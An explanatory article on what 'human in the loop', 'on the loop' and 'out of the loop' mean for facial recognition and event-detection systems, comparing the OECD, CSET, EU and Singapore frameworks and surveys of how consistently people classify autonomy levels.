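# Human-on-the-loop oversight of AI recognition and monitoring systems

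## What do "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" mean?

Police forces, shops, schools, banks and online platforms use software to recognise people and things or to detect trouble. A recognition system assigns data, such as an image of a face, to a category or an identity. A monitoring system checks a stream of data, such as video or card payments, and flags events or anomalies. Both produce alerts, which report that a face matches or that an event has happened. An alert can keep a gate shut, freeze an account or lead an officer to stop someone in the street.

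These terms describe the part a person plays between an alert and its consequence. With a human in the loop, the alert takes effect only if a person agrees. With a human on the loop, it takes effect unless a person vetoes it in time. The terms are older than modern face recognition, and engineers, armies and lawyers have used them differently.

### From a face to an alert

As people pass a camera, live facial recognition compares their faces with a stored set. The software first finds each face in the video frame and crops it, usually turning and scaling the image so that the eyes sit in a standard position. A neural network then converts the crop into a template, which is a list of hundreds of numbers. Developers train the network to produce similar templates for photographs of the same person and dissimilar templates for photographs of different people. The individual numbers don't correspond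 to everyday features such as the width of a nose.

The system compares the new template with every template on the watchlist, the set of stored faces the operator is looking for. Each comparison produces a similarity score. A common choice is the cosine of the angle between two templates *a* and *b*:

cos θ = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The score is close to 1 when the templates point the same way and close to 0 when they have little in common. The operator sets a threshold, and any score above it raises an alert. With a lower threshold, the system identifies more of the people on the list, including those in bad light or half turned away, but it also raises more false alerts, meaning alerts about the wrong person or about an event that did not happen. A higher threshold has the opposite effects.

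Checking a claimed identity is much easier than searching for an unknown one. A phone or a passport gate compares its user's face only with that of the person they claim to be, while a watchlist search compares each passer-by with every face on the list, and each comparison could produce a false match. Suppose two different people score above the threshold with probability *f*, and the list holds *N* faces. If the comparisons are independent, a passer-by who is not on the list triggers a false alert with probability 1 − (1 − f)^N, which is roughly *Nf* when that product is small. An error rate of one in 100 million comparisons would be superb for a phone, but with a list of 10,000 faces it would produce about one false alert for every 10,000 passers-by.

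Retrospective facial recognition, in which an investigator searches a database of stored faces for a match to an existing image, has the same problem. It often returns a ranked list of candidates. Unless the operator also applies a threshold, the list will always have a top candidate, even if the person in the image is not in the database.

Even with only one false alert per 10,000 faces, a large share of alerts can be wrong. Suppose a camera scans 100,000 people who are not on the watchlist and 20 who are, and the system detects 80% of those on the list. It produces 10 false alerts and 16 correct ones, so 38% of the alerts are wrong when they reach the reviewer, the person who approves, vetoes or supervises the system's outputs. The 1 in 10,000 figure is the risk that the system wrongly flags a random passer-by, while 38% is the chance that a person it has flagged is the wrong one. The second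 figure depends heavily on how many listed people pass the camera. If only two do, the expected number of correct alerts falls to 1.6 and about 86% of alerts are wrong, even though the software has not changed.

Event detection systems flag events such as a fall, a weapon, an abandoned bag or an odd payment, without needing to identify anyone. They score a stretch of video or a transaction against patterns learned from earlier examples, or against what is normal for that place or account, and raise an alert when the score passes a threshold. A reviewer can check a face match by comparing two photographs, but reviewing an event alert means working out what is happening, often from a short clip. Event detection also has no natural count of faces from which to calculate a false alert rate, so operators may find it more useful to count false alerts per camera per day. If each of 500 cameras raises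 one false alert every ten days, the control room receives 50 false alerts a day.

### Four arrangements for one alert

The simplest way to tell the arrangements apart is to ask what happens if the person overseeing the system does nothing. For example, a football stadium might keep a watchlist of banned supporters, and the face of a man at the gate might score just above the threshold for matching a photograph on the list.

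| Arrangement | What the software does with the alert | If the reviewer does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Human support | Shows the two photographs on a steward's tablet; it has no connection to the gate | The man walks in |
| Human-in-the-loop | Prepares to lock the gate, and locks it only if the reviewer presses "confirm" | The man walks in |
| Human-on-the-loop | Starts a ten-second countdown, then locks the gate unless the reviewer presses "cancel" | The gate locks |
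| Human-out-of-the-loop | Locks the gate at once | The gate locks |

With both human support and human-in-the-loop, nothing happens if nobody responds. Under human support, the system cannot act on its output, so the steward decides whether to use the information and carries out any action. Under human-in-the-loop, the system prepares an action and carries it out if the steward approves it with a single press.

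The choice between approval and veto determines which mistakes an inattentive reviewer will make. If a reviewer never touches the console while all 26 alerts from the earlier example arrive, a gate that needs approval stops none of the 10 innocent or 16 banned people, while a gate that acts unless vetoed stops all 26. If the reviewer instead presses "confirm" every time, the gate that needs approval also stops all 26, as a fully automatic gate would. Requiring approval therefore protects people when the reviewer is absent or overloaded, but it does little against automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite contrary evidence or to miss what it does not flag.

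A veto is useful only if someone has enough time to use it. The veto window is the time between the system's output and its effect. Ten seconds may be enough to compare two photographs, but will not be enough if four gates start their countdowns together. As the window shrinks, a human-on-the-loop system becomes a human-out-of-the-loop system, even if it is still labelled "on the loop". Once the gate has locked, the man can complain to a steward, who can let him in, but that is an appeal rather than a veto because he has already been shut out.

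Which term applies also depends on which of the system's effects is meant. The stadium's software might store the man's image automatically, wait for approval before locking the gate, and leave the decision to call the police entirely to the staff. The same installation would then have three arrangements, and "there is a human in the loop" would be true of the gate but not of the stored image.

The arrangements also don't describe how capable the software is. The face-matching program could be identical in all four rows of the table. In *Humans in the Loop*, a study of how law treats people who work alongside algorithms, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) warn against confusing a system's capacity for autonomy with the presence of a human. They say a car that can drive itself in all conditions may still have a human in the loop if the person inside has the option of taking control and legal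 reasons to use it. This distinction also matters when reading classification schemes that refer to autonomy. For example, the OECD's *Framework for the Classification of AI Systems* (2022) uses "action autonomy" to mean the degree to which a system can act without human involvement.

### Where the levels came from

The distinction between approval and veto goes back to research on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. Full manual control was tedious and prone to error, and no machine could do the whole job alone. The report proposed a scale of ten levels of automation in response to the view that a system is either automated or not. Most people held that view at the time, Thomas Sheridan later wrote in the textbook *Modeling Human–System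 Interaction*.

*Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) reproduces a ten-level scale of how much of a job the computer does. At level 1 the human does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out. At levels 2 to 4 the computer supports the human by finding options, recommending one, or selecting an action that the human may or may not take. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves. At level 6 it selects an action and "informs human in plenty of time to stop it". From level 7 upwards the computer does the whole job, and the levels differ mainly in what it tells the human afterwards. Human-in-the-loop is thus level 5 and human-on-the-loop is level 6. If the human does not respond, the computer does not act at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

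Most later readers met the scale in a shortened form that changed level 6. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) prints the condensed table that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, in which the computer allows the human "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". The original wording gave the human plenty of time. Neither version specifies how long, so a system could allow half a second or an hour and still qualify as level 6 under the shorter wording, though only the hour seems to fit the original description.

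Johnson and colleagues also criticize the original table's list of functions for the human and the computer. The list included requesting options, selecting an action, approving it and starting it, but not stopping it, even though level 6 depends on that function. They also object that later researchers applied the table to whole activities by teams of people and machines, although its full title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". They observe that almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if one defines its task narrowly enough. The stadium that stores, locks and calls the police is a small example of this problem. Sheridan himself remarked that readers had taken the level descriptions more seriously than anyone expected.

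The clearest names for the distinction come from aviation. Endsley (1987), in *The Application of Human Factors to the Development of Expert Systems*, asked how designers of advanced cockpits should divide work between a pilot and an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from specialists' knowledge, given the pilot's workload and situation awareness (the pilot's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next). Endsley's scale had five steps: the pilot worked alone, the system gave recommendations, the system acted with the pilot's consent, it acted unless the pilot vetoed the action, or it acted with no pilot involvement. The last four are the arrangements in the table. Researchers still test them as separate conditions. *Teammates Instead of Tools* (2022) tested advice, consent and veto, among other conditions, in an experiment where people identified targets with the help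 of drones. One participant who disliked the veto condition would "rather confirm first before the drone does".

### Three meanings of "out of the loop"

In this research tradition, "out of the loop" has a much wider meaning than it has in debates about AI. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, apply it to any operator whom automation has removed from direct, real-time control, including people who supervise a computer, monitor displays for a critical event, or accept or reject what the computer does. By this standard, the stadium reviewer who presses "confirm" and the one who watches the countdown are both out of the loop.

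The wider usage reflects a worry about attention. People who only watch tend to lose track of the system's state, trust it too much, and forget how to do the job themselves. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, gave people an expert system for a navigation task and then made it fail. Poor situation awareness accompanied slower decisions after the failure, and the most likely cause was the shift from actively working through the problem to passively receiving an answer. Kaber and Endsley cite the 1987 crash of a Northwest Airlines MD-80 at Detroit, which killed all but one person on board. The crew had not set the flaps and slats for take-off and relied on an automatic system to warn them. That system failed, and they took its silence to mean that all was well.

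The narrower meaning spread through the debate about weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, sorted robotic weapons into three groups: those that select targets and use force only on a human command (in the loop), those that do so under an operator who can override them (on the loop), and those that do so with no human input (out of the loop). The report notes that people already "often" divided such weapons this way. Two days later the US Defense Department issued its first public policy on autonomy in weapons, calling much the same groups semi-autonomous, human-supervised autonomous and autonomous. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) points out that the directive confined supervised weapons to local defence against attacks that were too fast or too numerous, and barred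 them from selecting people as targets. *Losing Humanity* also counts even a weapon described as supervised as fully autonomous if supervision is so limited that the operator cannot really intervene, a condition that matters well beyond weapons.

Lawyers have gone in the opposite direction. Crootof and colleagues define a human in the loop as anyone involved in a single, particular decision made together with an algorithm. The definition deliberately includes people whom others would place on the loop. It also includes people who achieve nothing, because laws regularly put a person into an automated process without checking that they can do the job. A reviewer who approves every alert without looking would therefore be in the loop. Human Rights Watch's test for weapons is stricter, and if applied to the stadium, it would class even a reviewer with half a second to press "cancel" as out of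 the loop.

The disagreement is partly about two different facts. One is whether an alert takes effect when nobody acts. This depends on the system's design, and an inspector can check it in the software's settings. The other is whether the reviewer catches mistakes, which someone has to measure. Defining the terms by what happens when nobody acts keeps these facts separate. By that definition, a stadium gate can have a human in the loop even if the reviewer there fails to catch mistakes.

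Another weakness of a single ten-level scale, according to Shneiderman's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), is that it allows more automation only by reducing human control, although good design can provide a great deal of both. A gate that locks by itself but shows both photographs, lets the reviewer pause the countdown and reopens with one touch is just as automatic as one with only a "cancel" button, and easier to control. Shneiderman also describes an earlier refinement by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, who split automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The loop terms describe only the last two. In live facial recognition, the software handles the first two alone under every arrangement in the table, so no reviewer looks at the 100,000 faces that pass the camera, and the four listed people whom the system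 fails to detect never appear on anyone's screen.

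## How do classification frameworks use the levels?

Governments and researchers use classification frameworks to describe different AI systems under the same headings, so that a regulator can compare a face-matching gate with a credit-scoring program. Several frameworks have adopted the loop terms, but for different purposes. The OECD uses them to describe a system. Researchers at Georgetown University use them to record how a system was running when it caused harm, and Singapore's data protection authority uses them to help companies decide how much to involve their staff. The definitions also differ, most of all for "on the loop".

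### Describing a system: the OECD framework

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published its classification framework in February 2022, after work by more than 60 experts. The framework describes an AI system as used in a particular setting, rather than the software in general. The stadium's face-matching program would therefore be described differently at the gate than in a police archive.

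The description has five "dimensions". People & Planet covers who uses the system, whom it affects, whether they can avoid it, and what it could do to their rights and well-being. Economic Context covers the sector, the scale of use, and whether essential services depend on the system. Data & Input covers where the data come from and whether they identify anyone. AI Model covers how developers built the model and how well people can understand its results. Task & Output, which includes action autonomy, covers what the system does and what action follows.

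The framework lists seven tasks. Recognition, which includes facial recognition, often outputs a single label. Event detection includes fraud detection and "intelligent monitoring". The other tasks are forecasting, personalisation, interaction support, goal-driven optimisation and reasoning with knowledge structures. A system can combine a task with an action, as in the OECD's example of software that detects fraud and then freezes a bank account.

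The level of action autonomy depends on how a person or machine turns an output into an action. The four levels correspond to the four arrangements at the stadium gate. No autonomy is human support, low autonomy is human-in-the-loop (the system acts if the human agrees), medium autonomy is human-on-the-loop (it acts unless the human vetoes), and high autonomy is human-out-of-the-loop (it acts without human involvement).

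These conditions leave several details unspecified, which may help explain why people who tested the framework in a survey often disagreed about a system's level. They set no minimum time for a veto. They don't define who "the human" is, so a guard, a bank clerk or the customer could fill the role. They also don't require this person to be able to judge the output. The framework records competence separately, under People & Planet, where users are classed as amateurs, trained practitioners or AI experts. In a worked example, the OECD rates a credit-scoring system as low autonomy and its user, a bank employee, as an amateur, meaning someone with no training. A reader who saw only the autonomy level would know that a person has to agree to the output, but not that this person may be poorly equipped to challenge it.

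The framework has no total score, and no level automatically triggers a ban, a duty or any other consequence. A government can enter the resulting description of a system in a public register of algorithms or use it as input to a risk assessment. The OECD left safeguards, compliance and enforcement to separate work. The framework does include a short note on why each property matters, linked to the ten AI principles the OECD adopted in 2019.

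According to the note on high autonomy, such systems raise "important policy considerations", particularly where they perform critical functions or could put human rights at risk. Another note covers systems at the three lower levels, whose users may be training the system or validating its outputs as they work. This raises questions of transparency and accountability. At the stadium, for instance, each press of "cancel" could become a training example for the next version of the face matcher.

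The OECD also gives warnings specific to recognition and event detection. Recognition systems need representative and unbiased data, and those that identify people by face or voice raise concerns about human rights and about adversarial attacks, which are deliberate attempts to fool the software. Event detection can improve safety, but it raises human rights concerns when an operator uses it to monitor what individuals do. For forecasting, the OECD says a human in the loop may be important for accountability, and for goal-driven optimisation it says humans may need to be in or on the loop. It makes no such suggestion for recognition or event detection. A fully automatic face-matching gate would therefore fall under two human rights warnings, one for its task and one for its autonomy, but the OECD does not indicate which level would be acceptable. Its closest thing to general advice is a remark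 that humans in the loop of certain processes, a human appeal process, or both are important for reducing risk.

### Recording what went wrong: the CSET taxonomy

A staff member of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) co-chaired the expert group for the OECD framework, but CSET's own scale has one level fewer than the OECD's and runs in the opposite direction. The CSET AI Harm Taxonomy classifies incidents rather than systems. It draws them from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI systems that caused or could have caused harm.

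*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) defines AI harm by four elements: (1) an entity experiences (2) a harm event or harm issue (3) directly linked to the behaviour of (4) an AI system. In a harm event the harm definitely happened, while in a harm issue it could have. A direct link means the harm would not have occurred without the AI's behaviour. This link remains even if an officer approved the software's match, because without the match there would have been nothing to approve.

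The taxonomy separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm. It tracks three kinds of intangible harm: harmful content, different treatment because of a protected characteristic such as race, and violations of civil or human rights or democratic norms. Hoffmann and Frase left a separate category for privacy violations to possible later editions. An annotator might therefore record no harm from a camera that scans 100,000 innocent people and leads to no wrongful stop, unless the annotator judged the scanning itself to be a rights violation.

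The autonomy field records how the system was operating at the time of the incident. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* define level 1 as a system operating independently, with no simultaneous human oversight. At level 2, the system decides or acts by itself, but a human "actively observes the behavior" and can override it in real time. At level 3, the system suggests a decision or action, and a human actively chooses to go ahead. Level 1 is therefore the most autonomous, whereas on Sheridan and Verplank's scale the human does nearly everything at level 1. CSET also has no separate level for systems that support a human, so a tablet that shows a steward two photographs and a gate that waits for "confirm" both belong at level 3.

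The requirement to observe matters most for on-the-loop systems. Under the OECD's conditions, the stadium gate with a countdown is on the loop as long as someone could press "cancel". Under the wording in the charts, the gate drops from level 2 to level 1 when the reviewer leaves the desk, even though the software stays the same. The charts' wording suits a taxonomy of incidents, because an investigator wants to know who was there when the harm occurred.

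CSET has defined level 2 in more than one way, however. The definition for annotators, in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, requires only that a human "can observe and override" the system's decisions in real time, while Hoffmann and Frase write that humans "provide oversight" and are able to intervene. An annotator reading about an unattended control room could defend level 2 under the looser wording and level 1 under the stricter one. Two annotators classified each incident independently, and colleagues then reviewed their work, but this can't settle a case in which the definitions differ.

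CSET staff annotated nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, before the work stopped, according to a note in the taxonomy's repository (CSET, 2023). The AI Incident Database's charts show 16 incidents in law enforcement, 14 of which met CSET's definition of AI harm. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* still bases ten of its 13 categories on CSET's harm categories, and uses a language model to classify the reports.

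Hoffmann and Frase hoped that recording autonomy would improve understanding of what requirements for a human in the loop can achieve and where they fail. Incident counts alone can't show this, because they leave out the systems that ran without trouble. Suppose a database held 60 incidents with a human in the loop and 20 with no human involved. The systems with a human in the loop would have three times the incident rate of the others if both kinds were equally common, but less than a third of it if they were ten times as common. An incident database is therefore better suited to showing how a human check failed in a particular case than how often such checks fail.

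### Other meanings in Europe and Singapore

The *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), written by the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body to the European Commission, define three kinds of human oversight. Human-in-the-loop means that a human can intervene in every decision cycle of the system, which the guidelines describe as often neither possible nor desirable. Human-on-the-loop means that a human can intervene during the design cycle and monitor the system's operation. Human-in-command means that a human oversees the system's overall activity, including its wider effects on society, and decides when and how to use it. The guidelines include the power to override a decision under human-in-command.

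On this definition, an engineer who sets the stadium's threshold in March and reads an error report every month is on the loop without ever seeing an alert. This is arguably oversight, because the engineer's choice affects all 100,000 people who pass the camera, while the reviewer at the gate sees only the 26 who trigger an alert. But the engineer cannot intervene as the gate closes on a particular man. The OECD's on-the-loop reviewer can, but may have no power over the threshold.

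Under the guidelines, the less oversight a human can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs, other things being equal. The OECD framework attaches no such requirement to weak oversight. The guidelines were voluntary and are separate from the EU's later legal duties.

The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), uses risk to determine the human role. It is also voluntary, and is for organisations that deploy AI at scale. With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect without a person's affirmative action, and the AI must supply enough information for an informed choice, such as the factors behind its recommendation and their weights. With a human out of the loop, the AI has full control and nobody can override it. A human over the loop, or on the loop, has a role between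 these two, monitoring or supervising the AI and able to take over when something unexpected or undesirable happens.

The example of a human over the loop is a driver who uses satellite navigation, picks one of several routes and can change the settings during the trip. This would count as human support under the OECD's conditions, because the navigation software can't steer the car and the driver can ignore it.

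A company chooses between the roles by placing its decision on a grid that measures how likely the decision is to harm someone and how severe the harm would be. PDPC's *Compendium of Use Cases* shows the degree of human involvement rising with both. An online shop that recommends food products can leave humans out of the loop, since a bad recommendation does little harm and the customer still decides whether to buy. The grid has no numerical boundaries. In a footnote, the PDPC says companies may also consider whether the harm is physical, whether it is reversible, whether the person can obtain recourse, and whether human involvement is feasible. For example, it considers a human in the loop unworkable in high-speed trading.

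The probability of harm depends on what counts as the decision. In the earlier stadium example, a visitor who is not on the watchlist has a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering a false alert, but 38% of alerts are wrong. If the stadium treats each scan as a decision, harm looks improbable and the grid points towards less human involvement. If it treats each locked gate as a decision, harm is quite likely and the grid points towards more. It is better to treat the locked gate as the decision, because locking the gate is what shuts someone out.

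The companies in Singapore's examples apply the labels to different things. Suade Labs, which makes software for financial regulation, puts a human in the loop for its product's results but over the loop for tuning the model, where some users prefer more false positives and others more missed cases. The second use is close to the European one, since it concerns a setting rather than a single result. Callsign, which helps banks verify customers' identities, says a bank might choose less human involvement for reasons that include operating costs and customer satisfaction, neither of which measures harm to the person whose identity is in doubt.

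DBS, a Singaporean bank, uses the label "human-over-the-loop" for its screening of money-laundering alerts. An older system without AI raises the alerts, and an AI filter then estimates how likely each one is to be false. According to the PDPC, staff do not review alerts that the filter is highly confident are false. They review the rest, and examine those with a high risk rating in detail. By the OECD's conditions, this single label covers two levels of autonomy. The filter has high autonomy when it dismisses alerts, because nobody sees them, but it only supports staff decisions on the alerts it passes on. If it wrongly dismisses an alert, a launderer can go unnoticed, but no innocent customer is locked out of an account. A bank that automatically froze accounts whenever its software was confident of a crime could use the same label, even though the risk to its customers would be much greater.

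AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of actions towards a goal, have prompted newer scales. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An approver steps in only when the agent gets stuck or reaches a consequential action. An observer can follow the agent's activity and use an emergency off switch, which stops the whole agent and so differs from a veto of one action. Singapore has also issued separate guidance for agents, as the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners reported in *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

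### The definitions side by side

The frameworks agree most closely on the meaning of "human in the loop". Under the OECD, CSET and PDPC definitions, the system acts only after a person agrees. The Expert Group's definition is looser because it requires only the capability to intervene in every decision cycle, which a person who can veto every decision also has. The frameworks differ more on systems that can act by themselves.

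| Framework and level | What happens by default | When the person acts | Must anyone be watching? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, medium autonomy (on the loop) | The system acts | Before the action, by vetoing it | Not specified, but someone must be able to veto |
| OECD, high autonomy (out of the loop) | The system acts | Not at all | No |
| AI Incident Database, level 2 (on the loop) | The system acts | In real time, by overriding it | Yes in the charts; the annotators' wording requires only that someone can |
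| AI Incident Database, level 1 (out of the loop) | The system acts | Not while it operates | No |
| EU Expert Group, on the loop | The system acts | During design, and while monitoring its operation | Someone monitors the system, but not necessarily each decision |
| PDPC, over the loop | The system acts | When something unexpected or undesirable happens | Someone supervises, but how closely is not specified |
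| PDPC, out of the loop | The system acts | Not at all, as there is no override | No |
| Feng and colleagues, observer | The agent acts | In an emergency, by switching it off | No |

### An account frozen at night

Suppose a bank's software detects unusual card payments at one in the morning, when nobody is at the fraud desk, and immediately freezes the customer's account. The customer can call an appeal line, where an employee is authorized to lift the freeze.

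On the most natural reading of the OECD's conditions, this is high autonomy, because the freeze takes effect with no human involved. The appeal line belongs in a different part of the description, "optionality and redress", which has separate entries for outputs that users can challenge and outputs that they can reverse afterwards. The separate entry for reversal is a good reason not to count the employee's reversal as a late veto and classify the system as medium autonomy, even though the OECD sets no time limit for a veto.

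That entry also has a weakness, because the OECD defines optionality for both users and the people a system affects, but the possible answers refer only to users. In its credit-scoring example, the users are bank employees and the consumers are "impacted stakeholders". A bank could therefore record the freeze as reversible because its staff can reverse it, even if customers can rarely reach them.

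Under CSET's stricter wording, the freeze is level 1 because nobody was observing. It is also level 1 under the looser wording if the appeal line is the only human involvement. But suppose a duty manager had a laptop at home that showed each freeze and had a "cancel" button. The looser wording requires only a person who "can observe and override", so an annotator could choose level 2 even if the manager was asleep.

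Classification also depends on the type of software. If the bank used a fixed rule, such as freezing any account that sends more than a set sum to a new recipient, CSET would not count the freeze as AI harm, because its definition of AI excludes rule-based algorithms. The OECD framework, however, covers systems built from human-written rules.

For the Expert Group, the freeze can count as on the loop if staff helped design the system and monitor its performance, even if they see only monthly totals. The PDPC definitions are harder to apply. Their out-of-the-loop category excludes any option of human override, and this bank has one, so it could defend the label "over the loop". The appeal line could even weaken the case for involving a person earlier, since recourse is among the factors a company may weigh when it chooses the human role. The OECD framework treats redress and autonomy separately,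 so a better appeal line improves the entry for redress but does not change the autonomy level.

All four definitions would give the bank's system the same label, on the loop, if the software waited ten minutes before each freeze while an employee watched the queue and could cancel. The employee could then spare an innocent customer the freeze altogether, but a thief would also have ten more minutes to empty the account.

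## Can people tell which level a system is at?

The bank in the last example could receive several labels because the frameworks define their levels differently. But people also disagree when they use the same definitions. In tests, people who read short descriptions of a system have agreed less about its autonomy than about the harm it could do. The main experiment left out the veto, so it couldn't show whether people can tell human-in-the-loop from human-on-the-loop.

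### CSET's experiment

*Classifying AI Systems* (Aiken, 2021) reports a survey experiment that CSET ran in September and December 2020. The 361 participants, recruited in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, produced 1,831 classifications. Each person read one of four frameworks and then classified three to five systems from short descriptions. Frameworks A, B and C had two dimensions, autonomy and impact (the possible consequences of the system's decisions). Framework D, an early version of the OECD's, had nine. The systems included a missile defence system, a credit-scoring program, a tool that rates the quality of face images, and Caster, which predicts harmful interactions between drugs.

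Aiken called a rating consistent if at least 65% of users chose the same level, and accurate if experts had also chosen that level. The threshold allows for sampling error, so a consistent rating probably reflects a real majority. But the threshold is still fairly low. If 65% of users choose one level and the rest split evenly between two others, two users picked at random will disagree about half the time.

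Framework C performed best of the two-dimension frameworks. On average, its users matched the experts on 73% of impact ratings but only 48% of autonomy ratings. They rated impact consistently for five of eight systems, and autonomy for two. Users of Framework D rated autonomy consistently for only one of seven systems, Caster, which 76% of them rated as medium and the experts rated as low.

The users' answer was arguably the better one. The questionnaire for CSET's *Classifying AI Systems* said that a medium-autonomy system "provides predictions or recommendations for human action", while a low-autonomy system "identifies information for human decision-making". According to the description, Caster predicts drug interactions and scientists evaluate its output, so someone applying the definitions literally would choose medium. Aiken considers accuracy the weaker measure, partly because the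 experts did not always agree with each other.

None of the four frameworks had a level for a system that acts unless a person vetoes it. A person had to act at every level except the highest, where the system acted without human involvement. The experiment therefore tested whether people could distinguish systems that act from systems that advise, and whether they could distinguish one kind of advice from another.

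The results also depend on the threshold. When Aiken lowered it to a simple majority, the number of systems with a consistent autonomy rating more than doubled for Frameworks B and C, and rose from one to three for Framework D. CSET had been more optimistic in *OECD Classification Framework: Lessons Learned* (January 2021), its notes for the OECD. After the first 114 classifications with Framework D, CSET listed autonomy among the dimensions that people classified well, because a majority had matched the experts on all but two systems.

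### Why "action, decision, perception" worked better

Framework A had four autonomy levels: high, medium, low and none. Framework C had three, action, decision and perception, each named for the furthest step the software completes by itself. A reader can look for an action in a system's description, but "medium" only means something between high and low. People who forget its definition have to guess, and they may judge different things, such as how clever the software is or how much work it saves.

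It is hard to say how much the labels themselves helped, because Framework A also had longer definitions and an extra level, and its users saw no examples, while users of B and C saw three with their correct classifications. The cleanest comparison is between B and C, which had the same definitions and examples but different labels (B used "significant", "some" and "minimal"). Their users had similar average accuracy, and Aiken found that consistency on autonomy differed mainly between A and the other two. A later summary, the OECD's *Testing frameworks for the classification of AI systems*, claims only "some evidence" that descriptive labels help. The evidence that a summary table of the levels helps is stronger, because CSET gave one to only some users of Framework A, and those without it did significantly worse.

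Descriptive labels can also be hard to apply. In its worked examples, CSET classified a program that detects malware and reports its predictions to network administrators as decision autonomy. It classified another, which flags possible personal information in a dataset for a person to follow up, as perception autonomy. A face-match alert could fit either category, since it predicts who someone is and flags the match for a person to check.

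### The OECD's survey

In June 2021 the OECD asked people from government, business, civil society and academia to try its framework. It received more than 850 responses, but only 151 contained a complete classification of one of its seven example systems. The OECD reports an average consistency of 56% on the system's level of autonomy and 58% on the degree of human involvement. Both questions had three possible answers, so an equal split would have scored 33%. Consistency was higher on two other questions with three possible answers, at 70% for risks to human rights and 68% for effects on well-being.

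The face-image quality tool received a "Med" for both autonomy and human involvement. The rating describes agreement among respondents, not the tool's level of autonomy, and means that more than 50% but no more than 65% gave the same answer. Twelve people classified the tool, so if all of them answered, exactly seven agreed on each question. The same tool had produced one of the worst results in CSET's experiment. When two users of Framework A with the summary table rated its autonomy, they chose the same level only 28% of the time, barely more than the 25% expected from picking among the four levels at random.

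Agreement was lower still for the credit-scoring system, where no more than half of the 26 respondents chose the same autonomy level. This result doesn't fit the OECD's conclusion that people classify specific applications, such as credit scoring, more consistently than general-purpose ones, though that conclusion may be true of the framework as a whole.

### One credit-scoring system, two levels

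The OECD has also given its credit-scoring example two different levels. Its February 2022 report rates the example as low autonomy, but its slides for the framework's launch that month, *Enabling effective AI policies* (2022), rate credit scoring as "Medium (human on-the-loop)". The medium rating doesn't fit the description CSET gave its respondents well, because that description has a human review the score and decide whether to grant the loan.

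The change in the meaning of "medium" may explain the discrepancy. When CSET ran its experiment, a medium-autonomy system made recommendations for a person to act on, which describes credit scoring fairly well. By May 2021, the OECD had redefined medium in its consultation draft as acting unless a human vetoes. The OECD (2021) still used the older meaning in slides for the same consultation, rating a hiring tool as medium because the tool "provides recommendation for human decision execution".

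| OECD document | Meaning of "medium" | Rating of credit scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested by CSET, December 2020 | The system recommends and a person acts | No consistent rating by users |
| Consultation draft, May 2021 | The system acts unless a person vetoes | Low |
| Consultation slides, June 2021 | Older meaning, in the hiring example | Low |
| Final report, February 2022 | The system acts unless a person vetoes | Low |
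| Launch slides, February 2022 | "Human on-the-loop" | Medium |

Whoever prepared the launch slides may have kept an old rating and added the new label for it. A reader who saw only the slides would think the bank's software could refuse a loan while the employee did nothing.

### Where the disagreement comes from

In its January 2021 notes, CSET asked how anyone would know "where the system starts and ends". One of the test systems, C-CORE, finds icebergs in satellite images and automatically enters them into a marine safety database, which officials use to evaluate shipping routes. The system acts without human involvement if it ends at the database, but only supports a human decision if it includes the choice of route. Rating each step separately would avoid much of this problem, but both surveys asked for one level per system.

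Missing information about how people use a system causes similar trouble. Respondents were told that developers use the face-image tool's scores to help judge whether an image is reliable, but not in what setting. They placed the tool in sectors ranging from information and communication to public administration, and 64% thought it posed a risk to fundamental rights. Aiken suspects they were thinking of public debates about facial recognition. The setting can also change the autonomy level. In a laboratory, a poor score might only prompt a developer to recheck an image, while a passport office could use the same score to reject an applicant's photograph automatically.

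CSET also noted that the framework didn't record whether anyone could reverse a decision, which it considered relevant to both impact and autonomy. Respondents who thought a reversible decision left more control with humans could show this only by choosing a lower autonomy level, while others might have ignored reversibility. The 2022 framework deals with this by recording reversal under redress.

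After its survey, the OECD rephrased several questions and told users to apply some criteria with inconsistent answers only where "objective and consistent information is available". This caveat appears on technical maturity (68% consistency) and the structure of the data (60%), but not on action autonomy (56%).

### Would trained raters do better?

Most of CSET's respondents were not specialists, and only 13% reported high familiarity with AI. They spent just under 11 minutes on average on the whole survey. The survey covered so few systems that one more system with a consistent rating would have raised Framework C's result for autonomy from 25% to 38%. Respondents also worked only from a short description, whereas an inspector could ask the operator questions or watch the system run.

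CSET also tested 11 US government officials. They matched the experts on 58% of ratings, compared with 52% for the online respondents. They too agreed more often about impact (57% of ratings were consistent) than about autonomy (29%). This suggests that the difficulty isn't confined to lay people, but the evidence is weak because only four to six officials rated each system.

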